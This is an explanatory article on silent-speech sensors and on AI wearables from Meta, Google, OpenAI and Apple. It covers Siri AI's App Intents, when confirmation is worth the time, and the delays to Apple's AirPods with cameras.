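Meta has also applied for a patent on silent speech. The US patent office published the application, US20260253591A1, on 27 August 2026. Its priority date, which examiners use to judge whether an invention is new, is 25 February 2025. That is 11 months before Apple announced its purchase of Q.ai, so Meta was not reacting to the deal.

GreyB's *Meta Smart Glasses Patent Could Let You Use Them*, an analysis by a patent consultancy, explains how the device would choose between sensors:

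- For normal speech, ordinary microphones are enough.
- For whispers, contact microphones on the skin add the vibrations that travel through the face.
- For mouthed words, electrodes measure muscle activity and a motion sensor follows the movement.
- For words the wearer articulates with hardly any movement, the device relies mainly on the electrodes.

The sensors could sit around the nose, on the arms of the glasses and behind the ears, and an earbud could add readings from closer to the jaw. To save power, a simple sensor would detect the start of speech and turn on the others, much as Q.ai's device switches from idle to active mode.

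Q.ai's laser needs a clear view of the cheek but doesn't have to touch it, whereas Meta's electrodes need steady contact with the skin. The application discusses how to maintain contact through hair. Keeping that contact may prove harder than decoding the words, because glasses slide down the nose and sit differently on every head.

GreyB describes the broadest claim as covering any wearable whose sensors touch the head or face, detect muscle contractions or vibrations from speaking, and work out the words. An examiner may well object to that, because AlterEgo's developers had used electrodes on the face to recognise silently articulated words years earlier. A narrower patent on switching between sensors seems more likely. Neither version would obviously stop Apple from using a contactless laser, and GreyB lists a 2020 Apple patent application that proposed sensing silent commands with laser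 light.

Meta may first use these sensors to tell whether the wearer is speaking. If a microphone picks up a voice but the sensors detect no movement in the wearer's face, the voice must belong to somebody else, and the glasses can ignore it. This should be much easier than silent speech because the glasses don't have to recognize any words. It is also close to improving audio in difficult surroundings, one of the two things Apple said Q.ai had worked on.

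### Cameras and bystanders

The main objection to Meta's glasses is that they can film people who don't know they are being recorded. The glasses point at whoever the wearer is looking at, so the wearer doesn't have to hold up a camera as someone filming with a phone would. Meta's safeguard is a small light on the frame that comes on during recording. Horne reports a 2026 discovery that users could start recording and then cover the light. Even a working light helps only if bystanders notice it and know what it means.

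The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has taken up the complaint and recommended clearer recording indicators, according to EconoTimes. But Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* notes that the newest model has the same privacy controls as before.

Face recognition would make the problem worse, because a stranger could learn the name of the person they were filming. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, sent video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a computer that searched the web for matching faces. They could find the names and home addresses of some people they passed. Meta replied that the glasses had no face recognition and that the students' software would work with pictures from any camera. That was true, but people are much more likely to notice a stranger pointing a phone at their face than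 one filming with glasses.

Meta has since announced that its glasses will get Private Processing later in 2026. This system, first built for WhatsApp, handles AI requests on servers designed so that Meta can't read the requests. It would protect what the wearer asks the assistant, and perhaps pictures of other people that the wearer sends to it, but it wouldn't help bystanders who object to being filmed at all.

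Schoon (2026), in *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular*, reports that sales of the glasses kept growing through several months of nearly constant backlash. But EssilorLuxottica's shares lost almost half their value in the year to October 2026, and according to the Reuters story, analysts attributed this partly to worries about privacy and sales of smart glasses.

Meta left the camera out of the audio model, which removes the most obvious complaint but also means the assistant can't answer questions about what the wearer sees. The microphones can still pick up a conversation at the next table.

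## Google's smart glasses and OpenAI's planned device

Google's first AI glasses go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026. Like the Ray-Ban Meta, they have a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. OpenAI, the third rival that the Financial Times named, has no device on sale, and its first will probably be a home speaker.

### Android XR and the companies behind the glasses

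Android XR is Google's operating system for headsets and glasses. "XR" stands for extended reality, which covers virtual reality and digital images laid over the real world. Izadi, who runs Google's XR work, writes that Google built the system with Samsung and the chipmaker Qualcomm. Samsung's Galaxy XR headset already uses it.

Google has tried smart glasses before. In 2013, early testers could buy Google Glass for $1,500. It had a small display above one eye and a camera that made bystanders uneasy. It looked like a gadget, and people nicknamed its wearers "Glassholes".

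This time Google has left the frames to companies that already sell glasses. Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, describes how four companies divided the work. Google makes the software, including its AI assistant Gemini, and Samsung helped build the electronics. Two eyewear brands designed the frames: Warby Parker, an American retailer with fairly classic styles, and Gentle Monster, a South Korean label with bolder ones. Izadi (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, and Warby Parker both credit Samsung with the engineering as a whole. Press reports refer to the same glasses as either Google's or Samsung's.

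Meta works with one eyewear company, EssilorLuxottica, while Google wants to work with several. UploadVR reports that Kering Eyewear, another competitor of EssilorLuxottica, will join later. So far the arrangement has only a limited resemblance to Google's approach to phones, where it supplies Android and dozens of manufacturers build their own hardware. Brown found the camera, buttons and speakers in the same place on every model, so the two brands are selling the same device in different frames. Android XR will be a platform for glasses, as Android is for phones, only when companies other than Samsung build their own glasses for it.

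The electronics also make the glasses harder to fit. Opticians can warm and bend ordinary plastic stems, but not these, so a buyer with a poor fit has to exchange the glasses for another size or style. Apple would face the same problem with any glasses with electronics in the stems. A sensor like Q.ai's would make it worse, because the sensor has to point at the right part of the cheek.

Google also plans glasses with a display. In December 2025, it was working on models with and without displays to compete with Meta in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Says First AI Glasses With Gemini Will Arrive in 2026* (2025). Google showed prototypes with displays in May, but Brown reports that the display glasses won't ship this year and have no firm launch date. For now, Google has no competitor to the Meta Ray-Ban Display.

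### What Gemini does with the camera and microphones

Microphones around the frame pick up the wearer's request, and small speakers under the stems play Gemini's answer. The wearer's phone does much of the heavy computing. For instance, the glasses send it the raw data from each photo for processing. That may be one reason Brown's pair never felt warm in half an hour of constant use.

Gemini can use the camera to answer questions about an object, translate a menu or add an event from a poster to the wearer's calendar. A feature called Guided Vision describes the surroundings aloud to people with poor sight.

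Gemini uses the camera only when the wearer clearly asks it to. Brown held up an object and asked "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?", and Gemini replied that it didn't know what he was looking at. Google's staff explained that he had to tell Gemini to look at the thing and say what it was. This rule protects privacy by keeping the camera from being used for every request, but it also gives people another reason to want silent speech, because they have to talk longer in public. Google's recommended wording has 12 words, twice as many as Brown's first attempt.

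Live translation relies only on the microphones. Izadi writes that the translated voice matches the speaker's tone and pitch. Pero (2026), in *Samsung and Google's Smart Glasses Are Meta's First Real Competition*, tried it with Brazilian Portuguese and could follow the conversation almost in real time. Two Google employees then spoke two different languages at once, and Gemini translated both into English without Pero having to select either language. A wearer who only wants to understand others doesn't have to talk while it runs, which is unusual for a feature of AI glasses.

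Gemini can also carry out tasks in other companies' apps. It can prepare a coffee order on the delivery service DoorDash while the phone stays in the wearer's pocket, and the wearer then confirms it. It can send a text to "my wife" without being given a name or number, because it can use personal information through the phone.

### Prices, sales and iPhones

Pre-orders for the glasses opened on 12 November. *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026) gives starting prices of $395 for Warby Parker's three styles and $449 for Gentle Monster's six. Prescription lenses cost extra. The glasses weigh about 41 grams, slightly less than Meta's audio model, which has no camera. Their 12-megapixel camera and nine-hour battery match those of the third-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which has the same starting price as Gentle Monster's glasses. Meta also sells much cheaper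 glasses, so Google isn't competing for buyers who mainly want a low price.

The Gentle Monster models sold out within hours, while Warby Parker's were still available four days later, according to Matei's *Half of Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear lineup sold out within hours* (2026). The quick sellout could reflect strong demand or a small first batch, and it's hard to tell which without knowing how many pairs Gentle Monster had.

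Google's glasses work with iPhones, starting with the iPhone 13 Pro from 2021. The only Android phones Mehta lists are Google's Pixel 7 and later, plus Samsung's Galaxy S and folding phones if they run Samsung's latest software. New flagship phones from other Android manufacturers therefore don't work with the glasses, even though a five-year-old iPhone does. Google and Samsung presumably saw more potential customers among iPhone owners, especially in the United States.

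However, iPhone owners may get less for their money. UploadVR reports that Gemini can open apps such as Uber and DoorDash and act inside them when the glasses are connected to an Android phone. Google controls Android and can let Gemini reach into other apps, but Apple sets the limits on an iPhone. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to open many iPhone features to other companies' devices, but Google isn't selling the glasses there yet.

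### First impressions

Reviewers have published only hands-on impressions so far, most of them from short sessions arranged by Google. Brown spent 30 minutes with finished glasses in New York and found them polished and comfortable, with better photos than he expected from such a small lens. He still wasn't sure why he would buy them, given the lack of a display, the short list of supported phones, the price and public hostility to camera glasses.

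Pero thought using them felt much like using Meta's glasses. The translation impressed him more than the visual questions did. Gemini could name the artist of a print on the wall, but Pero already knew the answer, and he wrote that he usually ends up "fishing for reasons" to use such features. He couldn't tell whether music sounded as good as on Meta's glasses, or how well the microphones block out background noise on a call, which matters for anyone who wants to give commands quietly in a busy place.

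Rutherford (2026) was more enthusiastic in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, and began to reconsider his doubts about glasses without displays. All three wrote before the glasses went on sale, so none could report what owners do with them after a month, which is what Brown and Pero have doubts about.

Google has gone slightly further than Meta to protect the wearer's privacy. It told Pero that it won't collect visual data from the glasses for its AI or keep images in the user's Gemini history. Contractors for Meta have reportedly watched owners' videos of people having sex and using the bathroom. Like Meta, Google relies on a recording light to protect bystanders, so the main objection to Meta's glasses also applies to Google's.

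### OpenAI's purchase of io

OpenAI, by contrast, bought a hardware team before it had a hardware product. On 21 May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design, announced in a video that OpenAI was buying io, a start-up Ive had founded with other former Apple staff. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, nominated the video as the most frustrating of the year because it revealed so little. Ive's co-founders included Tang Tan, who had led product design for the iPhone, and Evans Hankey, Ive's successor as Apple's head of industrial design. Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent and took charge of design for OpenAI.

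OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for io, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026). That is between three and four times what Apple reportedly paid for Q.ai. Press reports at the time put io's staff at about 55, or about $118 million per person, compared with $16 million to $20 million at Q.ai. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI paid in its own shares and already owned part of io.

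OpenAI's purchase of io brought it people who know how to design devices and get factories to make millions of them. Apple still has plenty of such people, even after losing some to io. Its purchase of Q.ai gave it a way of sensing speech.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

The most reliable public information about the device comes from a trademark lawsuit. In June 2025 iyO, a start-up that makes AI earpieces, sued OpenAI, arguing that "io" sounded too much like its name. Tan told the court that the prototype Altman had mentioned in the video was neither an in-ear device nor a wearable, and that it was at least a year from sale. In February 2026 OpenAI told the court that it would not use the name "io" for its hardware, and that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027.

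Tan's statement weakens the idea that Apple trails OpenAI in wearables. He was defending OpenAI against a maker of earpieces, so he had good reason to stress that the prototype was not one. But he made the statement to a court, where a false one could have serious consequences, and the later leaks are consistent with it.

Almost everything else reported about OpenAI's device comes from leaks. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cites a February report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI was developing a speaker and a lamp and considering glasses. The speaker's camera would help it learn about its users and their surroundings. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that the speaker has a battery, parts that move on their own, and no screen. According to another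 Bloomberg leak, it is shaped like a doughnut.

The leaked prices differ. TechSpot gives a price of more than $300, while *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, gives an expected price of $200 to $300. OpenAI may not have set a price yet.

张 also describes plans for a phone, relying largely on Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Asian component suppliers. Kuo argues that an AI agent needs to know a person's location, activity and messages to be useful, and that only a phone can follow these all day. The phone would have a customised MediaTek processor, and OpenAI has reportedly brought the start of mass production forward to the first half of 2027. Glasses and perhaps headphones would come later. If this is right, OpenAI will release at least two other products before its first wearable.

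### The delays so far

OpenAI has never publicly announced a launch date that it then missed, but its target has moved:

- In May 2025, when OpenAI bought io, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted to release a device by late 2026.
- In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Ive were still working on the assistant's personality, on privacy and on finding enough computing power to run it for a mass market.
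- In November 2025, Ive said in a joint interview with Altman that the device would arrive in less than two years, which allowed for a launch as late as autumn 2027.
- In February 2026, OpenAI's court statement ruled out deliveries before the end of February 2027.

The slip from late 2026 to some time after February 2027 is short for a company making its first device. Leaks since then have been fairly consistent, and both The Information in February and 张 in July gave early 2027 for the speaker. The problems the Financial Times described are more worrying than the delay. Deciding when an always-listening device should speak is hard even for a company with very capable models.

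### Dots on a speaker or in an earbud

A speaker that only answers questions would add little to the ones that Amazon and Google have sold for years, most of which, as 张 notes, ended up being used for alarms and weather reports. OpenAI now has software that could do more. Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that its personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts, even without being asked. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

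The July leaks predate Dots and describe the speaker's assistant as ChatGPT, with a system called GPT-Live handling conversation, so it is a guess that Dots will run on the device. Dots would suit a speaker, though. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has argued that phones don't suit agents because people open an app, do one thing and close it. A speaker doesn't require opening an app. If a Dot detected overnight that an airline had cancelled its owner's flight, the speaker could tell the owner at breakfast, suggest another flight and book it after the owner said yes.

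A camera would make some requests shorter, since the owner could hold up an empty coffee packet and ask for more. It might also help the device identify who is talking, which would matter in a family where only the adults should be able to spend money.

The missing screen would be a serious drawback for other tasks. The speaker's owner would have to listen to an email before sending it, instead of glancing over it as on a phone, and reading 150 words aloud takes about a minute. Many people would stop listening and just say yes. For purchases and messages, OpenAI will probably want a check like the final confirmation in Google's DoorDash example, perhaps on the user's phone.

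OpenAI could offer Dots as a wearable assistant without building a device. People can already talk to ChatGPT through an iPhone and AirPods, and Dots could work the same way, with Apple making the hardware. If Apple ever puts a silent speech sensor in its earbuds, it will have to decide whether to let ChatGPT and Gemini use it or keep it for Siri. Keeping it exclusive would give people a reason to choose Siri, which they might otherwise pass over.

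### Speaking to these devices in public

Wearers control Google's glasses by voice and touch. They can tap the right stem to pause music, swipe with two fingers to change the volume and press a button to take a photo. Anything more specific requires speech. Google's announcement in May included nothing like Meta's muscle-reading wristband, so wearers who need to stay silent, such as in a quiet train carriage, can mostly just listen to audio and take photos.

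OpenAI has not announced how users will control its device. A home speaker would avoid most of the problem with voice commands, because people are far less self-conscious about speaking aloud at home than on a bus, although they may still not want their family to hear everything. OpenAI will face the problem if it later makes glasses or headphones.

Amazon took a different approach with Bee, a start-up it bought in 2025. Bee's wristband listens to the wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders, so the wearer rarely has to give it commands. But it also records the people around the wearer, who may object to that more than to overhearing a spoken request.

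### Whether Apple trails all three

Apple's position looks different against each rival.

| Company | Devices worn on the body | Assistant | Phone | Commands without speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Several models of AI glasses | Meta AI and Muse | None | Touch, and a wristband with the Display model |
| Google | AI glasses from 10 December | Gemini | Pixel, and Android on other makers' phones | Touch, for simple commands |
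| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT and Dots | Planned, according to leaks | Nothing announced |
| Apple | AirPods and Apple Watch, but no glasses | Siri | iPhone | Simple gestures on AirPods and Apple Watch |

The claim is most accurate for Meta, which sold roughly seven million pairs of Ray-Ban glasses in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google partners with Warby Parker and Gentle Monster for Gemini-powered smart glasses*, while Apple has sold none. Meta has also had years to learn which features people use and what they object to, and that experience is harder for Apple to buy than a sensor. Snap could add to the competition a latecomer would face, since it said in 2025 that it would start selling Specs, lightweight glasses with a display, in 2026.

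Apple is only slightly behind Google in glasses. Google's first pair has no display, works with few Android phones and is on sale in two countries. Apple is further behind in AI models and depends on Google's for the new Siri. Google therefore benefits if Siri succeeds, and it also wants iPhone owners to buy its glasses, so the two companies depend on each other even as they compete.

OpenAI is behind Apple in wearables. Apple sells earbuds and watches in very large numbers, while OpenAI has no device on the market, and the only planned device it has described to a court isn't a wearable. OpenAI leads in assistants, and people already choose to use its assistant on iPhones.

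The Financial Times's view is easier to defend as a forecast. OpenAI has an assistant, former Apple designers and plenty of money, and Google's partnership with Samsung shows how a software company can get good hardware without building it alone. But Apple can also rely on a partner, by licensing a model from Google while it works on its own. If the reports about OpenAI's phone are right, the phone may be a bigger threat to Apple than any OpenAI wearable, because it would compete directly with the iPhone, which AirPods and the Apple Watch depend on.

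## Siri: what silent commands would control

A silent speech sensor can only supply Siri with words. If someone on a train mouths "tell Anna I'll be ten minutes late" and Siri can't send messages in the app Anna uses, they have to take out their phone, however well the sensor read their face. Suppose a sensor reads 90% of requests correctly and Siri can carry out half of those. Then 45% of requests succeed. Improving the sensor to 99% would raise this only to about 50%, while a Siri that could carry out 90% of requests would raise it to 81%.

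When Apple bought Q.ai in January 2026, it had still not released the Siri it had promised 19 months earlier.

### From the 2024 promise to iOS 27

Apple first showed a "more personal Siri" at its developer conference in June 2024 and built much of the iPhone 16's marketing around it. In March 2025 Apple confirmed the features would be late. According to The Keyword (2026), a team under Mike Rockwell rebuilt the assistant around a large language model, and in December 2025 Apple settled a class action by iPhone 16 buyers over the missing features for $250 million. Apple presented the new version, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and released it with iOS 27 on 14 September, still as a beta.

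The Keyword puts the gap between promise and delivery at 15 months, roughly the time from the announcement of the delay to the June presentation. The finished iOS 27 became available to install 27 months after the first demonstration. Apple's planned glasses and its AirPods with cameras both rely on Siri, so their launch dates could slip for the same reason.

Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training the software behind Siri AI. In its June announcement, Apple (2026) mentioned only its own models, which run on the device and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple servers that handle requests without storing personal data. Both accounts can be true, because a company can train its own model partly on another model's output, though Engadget doesn't describe the method. If Apple did this, Google helped build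 Siri but doesn't see what people ask it. That privacy would matter for silent speech, since people would use it for the things they least want others to hear.

### What Siri can do in December 2026

Siri AI can search the user's messages, emails and photos, for instance to find a restaurant that a friend recommended. It can also look things up on the web, answer questions about what is on the screen, draft emails and edit sets of photos. People can talk to it through AirPods or an Apple Watch, so they can already use it without holding a phone. It can do some tasks in other companies' apps, such as sending a WhatsApp message or playing an Audible book.

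Many people still can't use the new Siri. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, and it was available only in English until Apple added five languages on 26 October. Apple has not released it on any device in China or on iPhones in the European Union. If Apple sold earbuds with a silent speech sensor in the EU now, iPhone owners there could only use them to control the old Siri.

Heavy users may also run into limits. 9to5Mac reported in September that Apple would restrict some features that depend on its servers and give more access to subscribers to most paid iCloud plans. Those limits would matter much more if silent speech made Siri convenient enough to use fifty times a day.

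### How a spoken request becomes an action

Siri works inside apps through App Intents, Apple's framework for apps to offer individual actions to Siri. Each action comes with a list of the details it needs. In *App Intents are how Siri AI gets things done in your apps*, Caruana (2026) gives the examples of a to-do app that offers "add a task to a list" and a music app that offers "play this album". Similarly, a ride-hailing app could offer "book a ride", which a user might request by saying "get me a ride to Pat's house".

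1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A silent speech sensor would replace only this step.
2. Siri compares the text with the actions that apps offer, and picks "book a ride".
3. Siri fills in the details. The phone's location can supply the pick-up point, but Siri has to link "Pat's house" to a particular contact and address. If a detail is missing, the app can ask for it. In a demonstration by Apple, an app asks the user to name a new timer when another one is already running.
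4. Siri or the app asks the user to confirm, if a mistake could do harm.
5. The app's own code makes the booking on the iPhone and returns a result, which Siri can read out.

Earbuds or glasses need no apps of their own because the app runs on the iPhone. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported in November that Apple plans to make this the main feature of its glasses, according to Inquisitr's *Apple plans iPhone-tethered smart glasses for 2027, Bloomberg reports* (2026). One of his examples was booking an Uber.

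Until now, the second step has been the bottleneck. Siri AI understands free phrasing only for categories that Apple defined in advance, such as messages and calendars. Apps that fit none of them have to rely on fixed phrases that include the app's name. *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes developers including Jordan Morgan, who complained of having to squeeze apps "into boxes Apple picked".

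### The iOS 27.3 rollout

On 3 November Apple opened a preview in the iOS 27.3 beta that lets developers offer Siri any action they like. *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that each app can offer up to 40 actions and that Private Cloud Compute processes the requests, so they presumably need an internet connection. Developers can also write "skills", instructions that teach Siri to combine up to 32 steps. A single request might then find tonight's restaurant in the calendar, book a ride there and text a friend the arrival time. This would suit silent speech because a few mouthed words could start a long task, but a misread word could spoil several steps.

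The preview would shorten some commands too. While a ride-hailing app shows a trip's progress on the phone, the user can say "change the ride address" without naming the app. If a sensor got each word right 95% of the time, and errors were independent, it would read all four words correctly 81% of the time. Adding "in" and the app's name would reduce this to 74%. App names are often invented words or very common ones, and either can cause trouble. The makers of Things, a to-do app, tell users to say "in Things" because Siri may otherwise put the task in Apple's Reminders app. If a sensor missed those two words, the task could end up in the wrong app without anyone noticing.

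Gurman reported that Apple would introduce support for its own apps in December and for other companies' apps in 2027. Apple had not released the December update by 4 December, when Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) described a release between 11 and 14 December as likely. Apple has promised only "December". MacDailyNews' *What's new in Apple's third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) lists 14 Apple apps that have the new actions in the beta, including Mail, Maps and Messages. Examples of these actions are scheduling a message and unsubscribing from a mailing list.

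Other companies' apps will take longer. Apple expects the first of them to reach customers within a few months and will accept submissions to its App Store in spring, but EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026) notes that Apple has set no specific date for either. Each developer then has to adapt its app. The ride-hailing example might therefore be possible on an iPhone in 2027, with or without silent speech.

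### Whispering and mouthing to Siri

Apple has not announced any use of Q.ai's work in Siri. On the day of the purchase, Bloomberg wrote that the technology could help Apple improve audio products and "AI features like Siri", but gave no details.

Whispered requests have the best support, because Apple said that Q.ai had worked on whispered speech. Commentators made the connection to Siri. Cult of Mac's *Apple acquires Q.ai in $2 billion bet on next-gen AI 'silent speech'* suggested that people could whisper to an assistant in a classroom, and that this would be especially useful with a screenless AI pin that Apple was reportedly developing. The same article suggested that Apple's glasses could watch the wearer's face and read mouthed requests. Q.ai's patents do include a version of its sensor on a glasses frame.

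People now start Siri by saying "Hey Siri", pressing a button or swiping the screen. Saying "Hey Siri" aloud would defeat the purpose of a silent request, so a silent version would need some other signal. The patent *Facial movements wake up wearable* describes waking the device when cheek movement indicates that the wearer is about to speak. Cheek movement alone isn't enough, because the cheek also moves when the wearer chews or talks to a friend. Combining the sensor with a microphone might help. If the face is forming words and the microphone picks up no voice, the words are probably meant for the device, though the wearer could also be singing along to a song under their breath.

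The clearest description of distinguishing the wearer's voice from other people's is in Meta's patent application, not in anything Apple has published about Siri. This would be an obvious use for Q.ai's sensor too, so that Siri could ignore a television or a stranger.

### One misread name

If a user mouths "get me a ride to Pat's house", the sensor could easily read "Pat's" as "Matt's", because both names begin with closed lips and silent speech lacks the sound that distinguishes them.

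The wrong name doesn't affect Siri's choice of action, because the request is still for a ride. In the third step, Siri looks for Matt in the user's contacts. If there is no Matt, the search fails and Siri can ask who the user meant. But if there is one, Siri finds his address and nothing prompts it to check the name, so the mistake gets through.

Siri could do better if the sensor's software passed on both names and their probabilities, which Q.ai's neural network already calculates. Siri might then find dinner with Pat at seven in the user's calendar, or ask "Pat or Matt?" Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* explains that Siri may ask which of several items a person meant before it runs an action. It is unknown whether Siri would do this for an uncertain word from a sensor.

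If Siri doesn't ask a question at that point, confirmation is the last chance to stop the booking. Siri might say, "A ride to Matt's, 12 Mill Lane, for eighteen dollars. Book it?" This works well for silent speech because the user can hear the difference between two names that look the same on the cheek. The answer is also much easier to read than the request, since the software only has to distinguish "yes" from "no". The user could also nod, which some AirPods can already detect. If Siri misreads the name and nobody checks, a driver sets off for the wrong house and the user may have to pay a cancellation fee.

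### Timers, payments and the time it takes to confirm

In its documentation for *requestConfirmation()*, Apple tells developers to request confirmation before anything "destructive or unsafe". The system can also require confirmation or an unlocked device on its own, based on what Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* calls "dynamic risk evaluation".

Hearing the 12-word question about Matt's house takes between four and five seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. With a nod, the exchange takes about five seconds, longer than mouthing the request did. Whether the confirmation is worth that time depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause.

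Siri can set a timer at once and say how long it is, because if the sensor reads "fifteen minutes" as "fifty", the user can correct it in about ten seconds. But if Siri sends a friend $50 instead of $15, getting the money back might take 20 minutes, assuming the friend is willing to return it. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the sensor misreads one request in 20 and that users catch 90% of mistakes when Siri asks them to confirm. They leave out the few seconds it takes to repeat a request.

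| Request | Time to put a mistake right | Average time lost per request, no confirmation | Average time lost per request, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Send money | 20 minutes | 60 seconds | About 11 seconds |

Confirming every timer would waste ten times as much time as the mistakes do, while confirming payments saves most of a minute each time. In general, asking is worthwhile when:

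p × q × L > t

Here p is the chance of a misread request, q is the share of mistakes that users catch, L is the time lost to a mistake, and t is the time it takes to confirm. With the numbers above, the break-even point is a mistake that wastes just under two minutes, and asking for confirmation saves time only when a mistake would waste more than that. If the sensor misread only one request in 100, the break-even point would rise to about nine minutes, and Siri could ask far less often. A better sensor would therefore save time by reducing both mistakes and questions.

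People would probably catch fewer than 90% of the mistakes. At this error rate, 19 out of 20 confirmations concern a request that the sensor read correctly, and people who nearly always answer yes tend to stop listening. If they caught only half of the mistakes, the average loss for payments would rise from 11 seconds to 35. The risk that people stop listening is another reason not to ask them to confirm timers.

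Unlocking the phone is a stronger safeguard, but it is less convenient. If an app requires Face ID before sending money, the wearer has to take out the phone and look at it, at which point typing the amount would be just as easy. Still, Apple can't drop such checks. In the second beta of iOS 27.3, Siri AI could reveal content that apps had locked behind Face ID or a passcode. Apple fixed the flaw in the third beta.

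Some actions are easier to undo when they go wrong than to confirm every time. The iOS 27.3 beta lets Siri take back a sent message, so a user who hears the wrong words in their ear can withdraw the message instead of approving every text in advance. This only works if they notice the mistake before the recipient reads the message.

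## AirPods with cameras, and whether they could read silent speech

AirPods are the most obvious place for Q.ai's work, because people already wear them and Apple described that work in terms of audio. *Apple AirPods with cameras are coming* (Nusca, 2026) cites estimates that lifetime AirPods sales will reach $100 billion in 2026. Reporters and analysts have expected a version with cameras since 2024. After Apple bought Q.ai, some commentators suggested that those cameras would read silent speech.

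### What AirPods already sense

Apple released the AirPods Pro 3 in September 2025 for $249. Each earbud weighs 5.55 grams, according to Apple's *AirPods Pro 3 Technical Specifications*. The earbud has two microphones that favour sound from one direction, a third that faces into the ear, a sensor that detects skin, and two accelerometers, one for movement and one for speech. The speech accelerometer responds to vibrations that the wearer's voice sends through the head, which helps the earbud distinguish that voice from those of people nearby.

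The earbuds also measure heart rate during workouts. Apple's *Introducing AirPods Pro 3, the ultimate audio experience* (2025) describes a sensor that shines infrared light 256 times a second and measures how much the blood absorbs. During live translation, the earbuds turn down the other person's voice and play a translation. The wearer's reply appears as text on an iPhone, or plays in the other person's AirPods if they have a pair.

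Apple introduced the $129 AirPods 5 in September 2026, bringing live translation to the whole AirPods range (Apple, 2026). Wearers can answer Siri by nodding or shaking their heads, but they still have to speak to ask for anything new.

### Hearing a whisper in a noisy room

Apple said Q.ai's work included whispered speech and audio in difficult surroundings, and AirPods could do better at both. Rekimoto and colleagues found that Voice Isolation missed whispers entirely, probably because whispering doesn't vibrate the vocal cords. The speech accelerometer therefore has little to detect, and the hiss that reaches the microphones resembles the noise the software tries to remove.

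A sensor that detects facial movement could tell the earbud when the wearer is whispering. Noise reduction software commonly splits sound into short slices of time and narrow bands of frequency, then multiplies the amplitude of each piece by:

G = S / (S + N)

S is the power of the wearer's speech in that piece and N is the power of the noise. The microphone measures only their total, so the software has to estimate each one. Suppose the microphone measures 8 units in one band while the wearer's face is still, all of it noise. If the total rises to 10 when the face starts moving, the software can attribute the extra 2 to the wearer, which makes G 0.2. In a band where the noise is 1 and the total rises to 10, G is 0.9. The software turns the first band down sharply and barely changes the second, which makes the whisper easier to hear.

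This works for the steady noise of a fan but not for a talkative neighbour, whose voice keeps changing. A neural network could compare the sound with the facial movements in more detail. Someone saying "s" nearly closes their teeth and makes a high-pitched hiss, while "ah" opens the jaw, so a sound that doesn't match the face probably comes from somebody else. If the network gets it wrong, the audio is muffled for a moment, which is less serious than a message with the wrong words.

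The benefit for ordinary speech would be smaller, since the accelerometer already detects when the wearer is talking. Apple might not need a new sensor even for whispers. Subtle sells earbuds that it says can pick up a soft whisper, and Apple could train its own software on whispers recorded through AirPods, then add the feature to existing AirPods with an update.

### The changing launch dates

In June 2024 Ming-Chi Kuo forecast that Apple would mass-produce AirPods with infrared cameras by 2026. He expected a part similar to the Face ID receiver, the infrared camera that detects light reflected from a person's face. MacRumors' *Apple Still Planning AirPods With Tiny Cameras* (2025) cited his forecast after Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple was exploring outward-facing cameras to supply information to AI.

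By May 2026, according to Bloomberg, the product was in late-stage development and Apple's testers were using prototypes. Apple had originally aimed for the first half of 2026 but delayed the launch because the new Siri was late, according to Engadget's *I'm already dreading Apple's camera-equipped AirPods*. In WIRED's *Why Apple Might Put Cameras Into Its Next AirPods*, an unnamed source said to expect a further delay. The source said the hardware was ready but Siri wasn't good enough at interpreting images, and that executives worried about taking a serious privacy risk without a compelling use for the cameras.

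The source was right about the delay, although the reported date changed several times:

| Date of report | Reported by | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Kuo | Mass production by 2026 |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg | Autumn 2026, if Siri was ready |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg | Late 2027 |
| Early August 2026 | Bloomberg | As soon as September 2026 |
| 19 August 2026 | Bloomberg | 2027 |
| 15 November 2026 | Bloomberg | Late 2027 |

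Part of the confusion came from Apple developing two models. MacRumors' *Apple's Camera AirPods Not Launching Until 2027 Despite Leaked Video* (2026) explains that B790 was a version of the AirPods Pro 3 with cameras, while B798 is a new generation. Apple had B790 on its 2026 schedule until August, then dropped it. Apple had intended to launch it at the AirPods 5 event on 9 September, according to MacRumors' *AirPods With Cameras Were Supposed to Debut Today, Now Delayed* (2026).

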